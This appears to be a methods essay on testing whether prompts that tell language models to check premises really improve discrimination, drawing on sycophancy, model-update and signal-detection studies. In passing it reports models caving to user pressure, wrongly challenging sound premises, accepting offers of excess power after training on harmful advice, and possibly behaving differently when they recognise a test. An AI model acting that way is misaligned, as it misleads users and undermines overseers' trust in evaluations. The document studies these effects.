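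Developers can't predict from a single reply how a model will respond later in a conversation. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), Nemotron 3 Super gave in to the first challenge 23.6% of the time, the lowest rate of the four models, but a counter-argument then made its position worse in 31.6% of cases. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small gave in more often at first but recovered about half the time.

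### Rewording the instruction or the premise

Softening a checking prompt does not always reduce false challenges. *SpecRead* (2026) describes a model that had to compare excerpts of hardware design code with a specification and report any violations. It reported violations in all 41 excerpts that had none. The researchers suspected that their instruction to "commit to a verdict" was the cause, so they replaced it with a statement that the excerpt might be fully compliant. The model still reported violations in all 41.

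That result comes from one model on a specialised task, and wording can matter a great deal elsewhere, as it did for Wagner's Qwen model. Side effects can also persist after rewording. When Pulipaka and colleagues cut their accuracy prompt to three sentences, it still made three of four models colder, and a version that explicitly allowed warmth still made two colder.

Rewording the user's question seems to matter less, as long as the premise plays the same part in it. In *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use stored information about a user, researchers paraphrased 50 items, and GPT-5.2 gave in to the user's views on 52% of them both before and after the rewording. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, found that the stronger of four models also handled paraphrased school maths problems well.

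Minerva-7B repeated far more falsehoods when a question presupposed them than when the prompt stated them openly. A checking prompt tested only on openly stated errors could therefore look much more effective than it is.

A user's instructions can also conflict with the check. Golsefid added contradictory directions to the maths problems, from mild suggestions to commands that claimed authority. Each model fell below 80% of its normal accuracy at some strength of direction. A user who ends a question with "just give me the number" creates a milder conflict, because the model can't both obey and explain that the number doesn't exist.

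None of these experiments compares the same questions with and without a checking prompt under each wording. A model's failure rate might stay the same after a paraphrase even though the prompt no longer helps, or it might change while the prompt helps as much as before.

### Other kinds of premise

Models' baseline rate of catching false premises varies widely with the kind of premise. Golsefid found that four models, the strongest of them o4-mini, reliably objected when a maths problem lacked essential information or cited invented evidence, but tended to calculate an answer anyway when the problem rested on something impossible. In the picture experiment by Ma and colleagues, models corrected about 56% of errors about what an object was, 41% about its colour or other features, and only 15% about where it was. The gap between the first two rates depended on which words the researchers had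 swapped, but the rate for location was low regardless. The models wrongly objected to only about 1% of the opening questions, which described the picture correctly.

Neither experiment used a checking prompt, so they show where a prompt has room to help but not whether it would. One reason to doubt it is that an instruction to look for a false assumption fits the error in "London, the capital of France" but not a shopping problem with no prices. A model that follows the instruction literally could correctly find no false assumption and then make up a price.

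A more general warning does help when the correct answer is missing. *It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered* (2026), a short lesson on prompting, summarises an experiment in which Handler, Bedi and Shah deleted the correct option from medical exam questions. Five leading models chose one of the remaining options about 70% of the time on average. Prompts that stressed safety reduced this to 48%.

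Gemini-2.5-Pro scored lower on other medical benchmarks when given the precautionary prompts of Zhu and colleagues. This is the closest thing to a test of whether an actual checking prompt transfers to other tasks. Those benchmarks didn't test for false premises, so the result shows that a tuned prompt can lower scores on other tasks, but not whether its benefits carry over to them.

### New models

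An update that makes a model better on average can still make it worse on particular questions. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the term "negative flips" for questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. With a checking prompt, the new model could miss false premises that the old one caught, or dispute sound premises that the old one accepted.

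Longer prompts may be more vulnerable to model changes. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested two fixed prompts for judging search results on successive versions of six model families. In nearly all the families, the prompt with a detailed rubric lost more correct judgements with each version change than the simpler one. Going back to an old version can be worse than upgrading. With the simple prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the correct judgements, and moving back lost 21.8%.

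The same instruction can also have different side effects in different models. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), an instruction not to defer to the user turned about a fifth of correct answers from DeepSeek and Doubao into expressions of uncertainty when the models answered without reasoning first. This happened much less often with Qwen. The accuracy prompt in FIGS raised the share of conversations that failed on warmth from 0.9% for both models to 25.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15.5% for the newer GPT-6 Astra.

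Over-correction is a particular risk because newer models may need less encouragement to object. On the bell-curve model, the precautionary prompt for cancer questions lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's threshold for objecting by about 1.3 standard deviations. Suppose a developer uses the same prompt on a better model that already contests 80% of false premises and 5% of sound ones. If its threshold fell by the same amount, it would contest about 98% of false premises and 36% of sound ones. If 13 of every 100 questions had a false premise, the prompt would add two or three justified objections and about 27 mistaken ones per 100 questions. The threshold might fall by a different amount, which a developer can find out only by testing the new model with and without the prompt.

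Such testing takes time. Tursio, a company that builds software on language models, needed a couple of months to move its prompts to a new model the first time, according to *Prompt Migration* (2025). It expects later moves to take a couple of weeks with a fixed set of tests to run after each change.

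## How to test whether the effect is robust

A checking prompt could fail for any of the reasons that may explain the null results in clinicians, and each reason would show up differently in a model's answers.

### From clinical explanations to tests on models

| Possible reason for a clinical null result | Test on a model | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors performed the step only in form | Remove or alter the written check, then let the model answer | The answer stays the same |
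| They lacked the knowledge | Ask for each fact directly in a separate conversation | The prompt helps only with facts the model gets right |
| They became more suspicious of everything | Add matching sound questions | The false-challenge rate rises along with the contest rate |
| The cases were unsuitable | Sort the questions by difficulty | The prompt helps only at some levels of difficulty |
| The effect faded | Ask the same questions early and late in a conversation | The gain is smaller late in the conversation |

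Models already write many checks that change nothing. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, studied four reasoning models on maths problems and found that 85–95% of their rechecks only confirmed an earlier step. Most of those steps may have been right, so this alone doesn't show that the checks were useless. But when the researchers cut short checks that seemed unnecessary based on past experience, the models used up to 20.3% fewer tokens and stayed about as accurate. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) describes similar behaviour in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, whose checks after an answer mostly repeated earlier reasoning.

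To test whether a written check matters, a researcher can start with a reply in which the model examines the premise and then answers. The researcher deletes the check from one copy, replaces it with meaningless filler of the same length in another, and reverses its conclusion in a third, for example by changing "London is not the capital of France" to "London is the capital of France". The model then writes the rest of each reply. If it corrects the premise in every copy, the written check wasn't responsible for the correction.

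If filler works as well as the real check, the benefit comes from the extra text, not its content. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found partial evidence of this in a different setting. A small model trained on harmful advice gave better answers when it reasoned first. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text had roughly half the effect, though that estimate is uncertain.

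This editing test can show that the answer depends on the check's conclusion, but not that the model examined anything to reach it. A model could write "the premise is false" about every question and then act on that verdict. Outsiders also usually can't edit the hidden reasoning of a closed model. They can still run the test if the check is a separate first step, because their own program passes the verdict to the next step.

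Missing knowledge is easier to detect in models than in doctors. O'Sullivan and Schofield argue that their SLOW cases needed no advanced knowledge, but they didn't separately test what each participant knew. With a model, a researcher can ask five times in a new conversation what year David Trimble won the Nobel Peace Prize, and count the fact as known if at least four answers are right. If a checking prompt raises the contest rate as much for unknown facts as for known ones, the model is probably objecting without knowing what is wrong.

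A test for general suspicion needs questions with true premises, including some that sound false. The paediatricians in *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists* read ten heart tracings: five with signs of a dangerous condition, three normal ones, and two with harmless abnormalities. A question like "Why did Einstein not win his Nobel Prize for relativity?" is similar to a harmless abnormality, because its premise sounds false but is true. A model that has only become more suspicious should do especially badly on such questions.

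The SLOW trial also shows how unsuitable cases can hide an effect. Participants got one of its ten cases wrong 98.6% of the time and two others about 90% of the time, so those three could hardly reveal a modest benefit. Kämmer and colleagues note that reflection may reduce errors at least in difficult cases, which is a reason to look for a gain at each level of difficulty. The researcher should measure difficulty in separate runs. If the "hard" questions are those the model just missed without the prompt, some of those misses were bad luck, and the model will do better on them next time with any prompt.

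### Where the comparison with clinicians breaks down

A model can answer the same question under every prompt, each time in a new conversation with no memory of the others, whereas a doctor who goes back to a case remembers it. Testing models also avoids the dropout seen in the SLOW study, where most recruits left after two questions.

A test of one model has only one participant. The SLOW trial gave ten cases to about 75 people, so it could provide some evidence about doctors in general but little about cases in general. By contrast, a test that gives thousands of questions to a single model can measure that model precisely but provide almost no evidence about other models.

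Models also have settings that people lack, such as whether they reason before answering, and these can change the result. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it harmful, and measured how often they turned down offers of more power or resources than a task needed. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model turned down such offers about as often as a copy trained only on correct advice (a difference of 1.2 percentage points). With reasoning switched off, it did so 30 points less often. A checking prompt could likewise appear to help a model only when reasoning is off, or only when it is on. Any test should therefore report the setting, and preferably try both.

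A model may recognise that it is being tested, as doctors in a trial do, and behave differently with real users. Kaplan found no sign that this affected the results, but couldn't rule it out. The questions that looked most like a test showed at least as much change as the others.

### The questions and the prompts

A single experiment can cover most of these tests. It starts with pairs of questions that share a topic, style and length but differ in whether the premise is true, such as why Trimble won the prize in 1998 and why he won it in 1999. A model can then tell the two versions apart only by the premise.

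Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) built pairs like this in *RPCBench* for assistants that recommend films, books and other products. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that the assistant could fulfil and then a near copy with one fault. One faulty request was for a book in type larger than 12 points, but the catalogue didn't list type sizes. A different model reviewed each pair. After removing duplicates and poor items, the researchers kept 4,623 of the 6,250 items.

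An even stricter kind of matching holds constant the knowledge a question requires. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked models whether it was wise to use a humidifier in a very dry room, and whether it was wise in a dangerously wet one. Both questions require the same fact about humidifiers, but they have opposite answers. A classifier given only the words of the questions did no better than chance on situations and tools absent from its training data. A set of false-premise questions should pass the same check.

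Each question then goes to the model under four conditions:

1. **No prompt.** The model receives only the question.
2. **A neutral prompt.** This is as long as the checking prompt and has a similar structure, but gives no hint of an error. For example, it might tell the model that if the question covers several topics, it should briefly deal with each one in a separate sentence.
3. **A checking prompt.** The model must examine the premises before answering.
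4. **A checking prompt with retrieved evidence.** The software looks up every question, sound or false, and passes on whatever it finds, including irrelevant results.

The test needs the neutral prompt because any extra instruction can change a model's answers. In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) gave small models a second chance at programming problems they had failed. One prompt contained information about their errors, and a placebo kept the same layout without the useful content. On 40 hard problems, the models solved 12 with the placebo and 10 with the real information. İşcan credits a prompt's content only if the prompt improves results over both the untreated model and the placebo. A checking prompt should meet the same standard.

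Comparing the last two conditions shows what the evidence adds, much as the Berlin experiment did with its list of diagnoses. If only the condition with evidence brings a gain, the gain is due to the evidence. A fifth condition, with evidence but no checking prompt, would show whether the prompt is still needed when the model has the evidence.

### Wordings, turns, premise types and versions

The effect is robust only if it persists under changes that a developer can't avoid. The experiment therefore uses five wordings of the checking prompt and five of the neutral one, assigned at random to the question pairs. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) describes a similar control, a long generic prompt with five paraphrases. Each pair also has several wordings. Kaplan used six wordings for each question about offers of more power or resources.

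The model answers each question twice, at turn 1 and again at turn 30, after a conversation on unrelated subjects. The earlier turns are the same under all four conditions. A weaker effect at turn 30 could come from the length of the conversation or from its content, such as 29 replies without an objection. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes an experiment that suggests how to separate these causes. The experiment replaced a model's earlier replies with neutral text, repeated until it matched the length of the originals. If the checking prompt works after 29 neutral replies but not after 29 real ones, the model is probably imitating its earlier replies, which raised no objections.

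The developer chooses the prompt's wording by testing it on some kinds of false premise, perhaps wrong dates and wrong places. The final test adds kinds the developer did not use, such as invented concepts and false causes. Without them, the prompt might do well only because the developer fitted it to the test.

Finally, the whole experiment runs on two successive versions of the model, with and without the prompt, because an update can change how readily a model responds even when its size stays the same. Dong and colleagues tested two releases of Mistral-Small-24B on their questions about whether to act. On a scale where zero is the correct threshold, one release was too reluctant (+2.18) and the other too willing (−1.10).

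Small technical differences can look like effects of the prompt. Kaplan found that the same unmodified model differed by up to about three points between servers, so all four conditions should run on the same servers, with the same limit on reply length. It also helps to run one condition twice and check that the difference between the runs is close to zero. In Kaplan's version of this check, the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance.

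### Measuring discrimination when the model never objects

The primary outcome is the difference in d′ between the neutral and checking prompts at the first turn. The researchers should commit to this outcome before collecting data, because an experiment with so many conditions will probably produce a large difference somewhere by chance.

A change in d′ is hard to calculate if the model rarely objects under the neutral prompt, as in Wagner's test, where the baseline was 0%. A common fix is to add half an objection to each count. If the model objects to neither kind of question, this fix gives a d′ of zero, so almost any checking prompt would appear to improve discrimination.

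Grading replies on a scale avoids some of this problem. A judge can rate each reply from 1 (takes the premise for granted) to 7 (clearly rejects it). Golsefid used a simpler scale for unanswerable maths problems: 1 for pointing out the problem, 0.75 for expressing uncertainty, 0.25 for neither addressing the problem nor committing to an answer, and 0 for a confident answer. Either scale can record hints of doubt that a yes-or-no count would miss.

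Each boundary between two grades acts as a separate threshold, with its own contest rate and false-challenge rate. Suppose that, with the neutral prompt, a model never plainly disputes a premise but shows some doubt about 15% of false premises and 7% of sound ones, for a d′ of −1.04 + 1.48 = 0.44. If the checking prompt then produced Llama's rates in Wagner's test, with a d′ of 0.47, discrimination would barely have changed, but the yes-or-no count would have shown only a rise from 0% to 74%.

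Sometimes even the graded replies will nearly all score at the bottom of the scale. The researchers should decide in advance that if more than, say, 90% of replies score there, they will use a different graded judgement. They will ask the model, in a copy of the conversation, how likely it is from 0 to 100 that the question rests on a false premise. This request also prompts the model to check the premise, so it may hide a benefit that comes from checking at all.

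The wording of the request can also affect the result. Dong and colleagues reversed some of their questions so that "no" meant acting, and found that 4 of 16 models had mostly preferred to answer "no". Half of the requests should therefore ask how likely the premise is to be true.

Readiness to object needs its own measure. Signal-detection theory, the source of d′, calls it the criterion, c:

c = −½ × [z(contest rate) + z(false-challenge rate)]

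A positive c means the model is biased against objecting, and a negative c means it is biased toward objecting. In the cancer experiment, Gemini-2.5-Pro's c fell from 0.99 without a warning to −0.35 with the precautionary prompt, while its d′ barely changed.

*Represented but misread* (2026) tests whether the threshold (c) can shift without changing discrimination (d′), using models that judged whether an AI had written a text. Telling the models that 80% of the texts were AI-written, rather than 20%, moved the threshold in 48 of 72 comparisons and left discrimination about the same. In the other 24, the models gave the same answer to nearly every text, whichever share they were told.

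Researchers could use the same method as an extra control for a checking prompt by telling the model that 80% of the questions contain a false premise, without asking it to check anything. If the model then contested false premises and wrongly challenged true ones as often as it did with the checking prompt, the instruction to check would have added nothing beyond a general tendency to challenge premises.

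### Judging whether the corrections are right

A model can object to a false premise and still give a wrong correction, so graders must also check each correction against the true fact. The graders, whether people or models, should not know which prompt produced a reply. Researchers can remove the prompts and shuffle the replies, though graders will sometimes be able to infer the condition when a reply cites retrieved evidence.

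Automatic scoring is risky because its errors can differ between conditions. Madiraju first used a text-matching rule to detect when models answered a question despite an unsupported premise. Checking 40 replies by hand exposed a gap in the rule. After correcting it, Madiraju found that the old rule had missed 21.3% of the replies to usable premises but only 4.0% of those to inert ones, which made the difference between them look smaller than it was. With checking prompts, scoring errors would probably make the effect look larger than it is, because a model told to look for false assumptions tends to use that phrase, which is easier for software to find than a gentle correction.

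*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) reports a more serious case, in which hand-labelling the replies reversed a finding that text matching had suggested. The hand labels have weaknesses too, because the author assigned them all and wrote the categories after a first pass through the data.

Using several judges and checking them against people is safer. Chen and colleagues had three language models score every reply and two graduate students score 500 of them. The students agreed with the models' combined verdict 82.6% of the time. A test of a checking prompt should make this comparison separately for each condition, because an overall agreement of 83% could hide a judge that scores replies under one prompt much too generously.

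Random scoring errors matter less. In Kaplan's experiments, the judge accounted for only 2–16% of the variability in the comparisons, so adding questions would have improved precision more than using a better judge.

### How many questions

With 120 sound questions, the 95% margin around Wagner's 57% false-challenge rate is about nine points either side:

1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 / 120) = 0.089

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from 48% to 66%. Reducing the margin to three points takes almost nine times as many questions:

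1.96² × 0.57 × 0.43 / 0.03² ≈ 1,050

That is enough to estimate one rate, but detecting a three-point difference between two prompts takes more questions. If each prompt is tested on separate questions, the researchers would need about 4,300 sound questions per prompt for an 80% chance of detecting it.

If both prompts get the same questions, only the ones on which the model changes its verdict matter. When it objects under both prompts, or under neither, the question says nothing about which prompt causes more objections. Suppose the verdict changes on 20% of the questions. The number needed is then:

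(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.20 / 0.03² ≈ 1,740

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculates that a similar example with less variable scores needs 969 questions to detect a three-point difference. Repeating each question also helps when a model's answers vary. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, asking each one ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repeats help less and less because they can't reduce the variation between questions.

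Questions about the same fact are not independent, and neither are different wordings of one question. On a reading test where many questions share a passage, Miller found that the true standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in an average, was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. The effective sample size of a test with a thousand wordings of 50 facts is therefore much closer to 50 than to a thousand.

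Resampling the facts by computer accounts for both the pairing and the grouping. In each round, the computer draws facts at random from the set, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the original set. It includes all the questions about each fact it draws, calculates d′ for both prompts and records the difference. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the differences form the 95% interval.

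### Showing that an effect is negligible

A non-significant result is compatible with no effect, but it may be just as compatible with a useful one. İşcan's models solved 10 of 40 problems with real error information and 12 with the placebo. By a rough calculation that ignores the pairing, the real information could be anywhere from 25 percentage points worse than the placebo to 15 points better. İşcan says the result is not evidence that the two are equivalent. Unlike most small null trials, the SLOW trial had an interval that excluded the gain its designers had hoped for.

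An equivalence test can provide positive evidence that an effect is negligible. It has three steps:

1. Before collecting data, choose a margin, the largest change that would be too small to matter.
2. Run the experiment and calculate the 90% interval for the change.
3. If the whole interval is inside the margin, conclude that the effect is negligible.

The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two tests, each with a 5% chance of a false result. The first is for a gain larger than the margin, and the second is for a loss larger than the margin.

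A reasonable margin for a checking prompt is a change of 0.1 in d′. At Llama's contest rate of 74%, a gain of 0.1 would lower the false-challenge rate from 57% to about 53%. A developer of medical software might care about a four-point difference and choose a smaller margin. It is most important to choose the margin beforehand, because anyone who sees the interval first can pick a margin that fits. Kaplan used five percentage points as a reference but admits to not having fixed it before the measurements.

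The required sample can be worked out from the earlier example, where the neutral prompt gave rates of 15% and 7% and the checking prompt gave 74% and 57%. If the errors in the two d′ values have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the change is about 2.2/√n, where n is the number of pairs. To have an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true change is zero, the margin must be about 2.93 standard errors:

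n = (2.93 × 2.2 / 0.1)² ≈ 4,200

With the 1,050 pairs that were enough for a single rate, the 90% interval would extend about 0.11 either side of the estimate, so it could not fit inside a margin of 0.1 even if the measured change were zero. With 4,200 pairs and a measured change of 0.03, the interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.09, and the change would count as negligible by this standard. With 120 pairs and the same measured change, it would run from −0.30 to 0.36, which would not settle whether the change is negligible.

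The estimate of 4,200 pairs, slightly fewer than Chen and colleagues built, is approximate. It would nearly double if the errors were uncorrelated, and it could fall because using several grades provides more information than the single threshold assumed here. The full experiment would need 134,400 replies: 8,400 questions under four conditions, at two points in the conversation, on two versions. That is a lot for a small research group but feasible for a company that depends on the prompt.

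An equivalence result holds only for the conditions tested. With reasoning on, Kaplan's model would have passed an equivalence test with a five-point margin, despite the 30-point change with reasoning off.

### Reading the results

*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which studies a model that assesses damaged buildings, counts a change as a threshold shift if d′ changes by no more than 0.10 and c changes by more than 0.10. The idea is sound, but the rule ignores uncertainty. With 120 questions of each kind, d′ could easily move by more than 0.10 by chance. The table therefore applies the margin to the intervals. "Within 0.1" means that the whole 90% interval is between −0.1 and 0.1, and "more than 0.1" means that the whole 95% interval is above 0.1. If the interval fits neither description, the result is undecided and the experiment needs more questions.

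Calling a gain brittle also requires clear evidence that it is smaller at turn 30 than at turn 1. A significant result at turn 1 and a non-significant one at turn 30 are not enough, because the second gain could be only slightly smaller than the first. Such evidence is harder to get for individual wordings. Each wording gets only 840 of the 4,200 pairs, so the experiment would reveal only large differences between them.

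| Verdict | Change in d′ from neutral to checking prompt | Objections and corrections | Other wordings, late turns, new premise types and the next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust gain | Rises by more than 0.1 | More false premises contested, with correct corrections; little or no rise in false challenges | The gain stays above 0.1 throughout |
| Threshold shift | Stays within 0.1 | Contest rate and false-challenge rate both rise | Discrimination stays about the same, though the size of the shift may vary |
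| Brittle gain | Rises by more than 0.1 in the original test | Same as for a robust gain in the original test | The gain clearly shrinks or disappears under at least one change |
| No useful effect | Stays within 0.1, or falls | Neither rate moves by more than three points, or the model makes more errors of both kinds | No gain appears under any of the changes |
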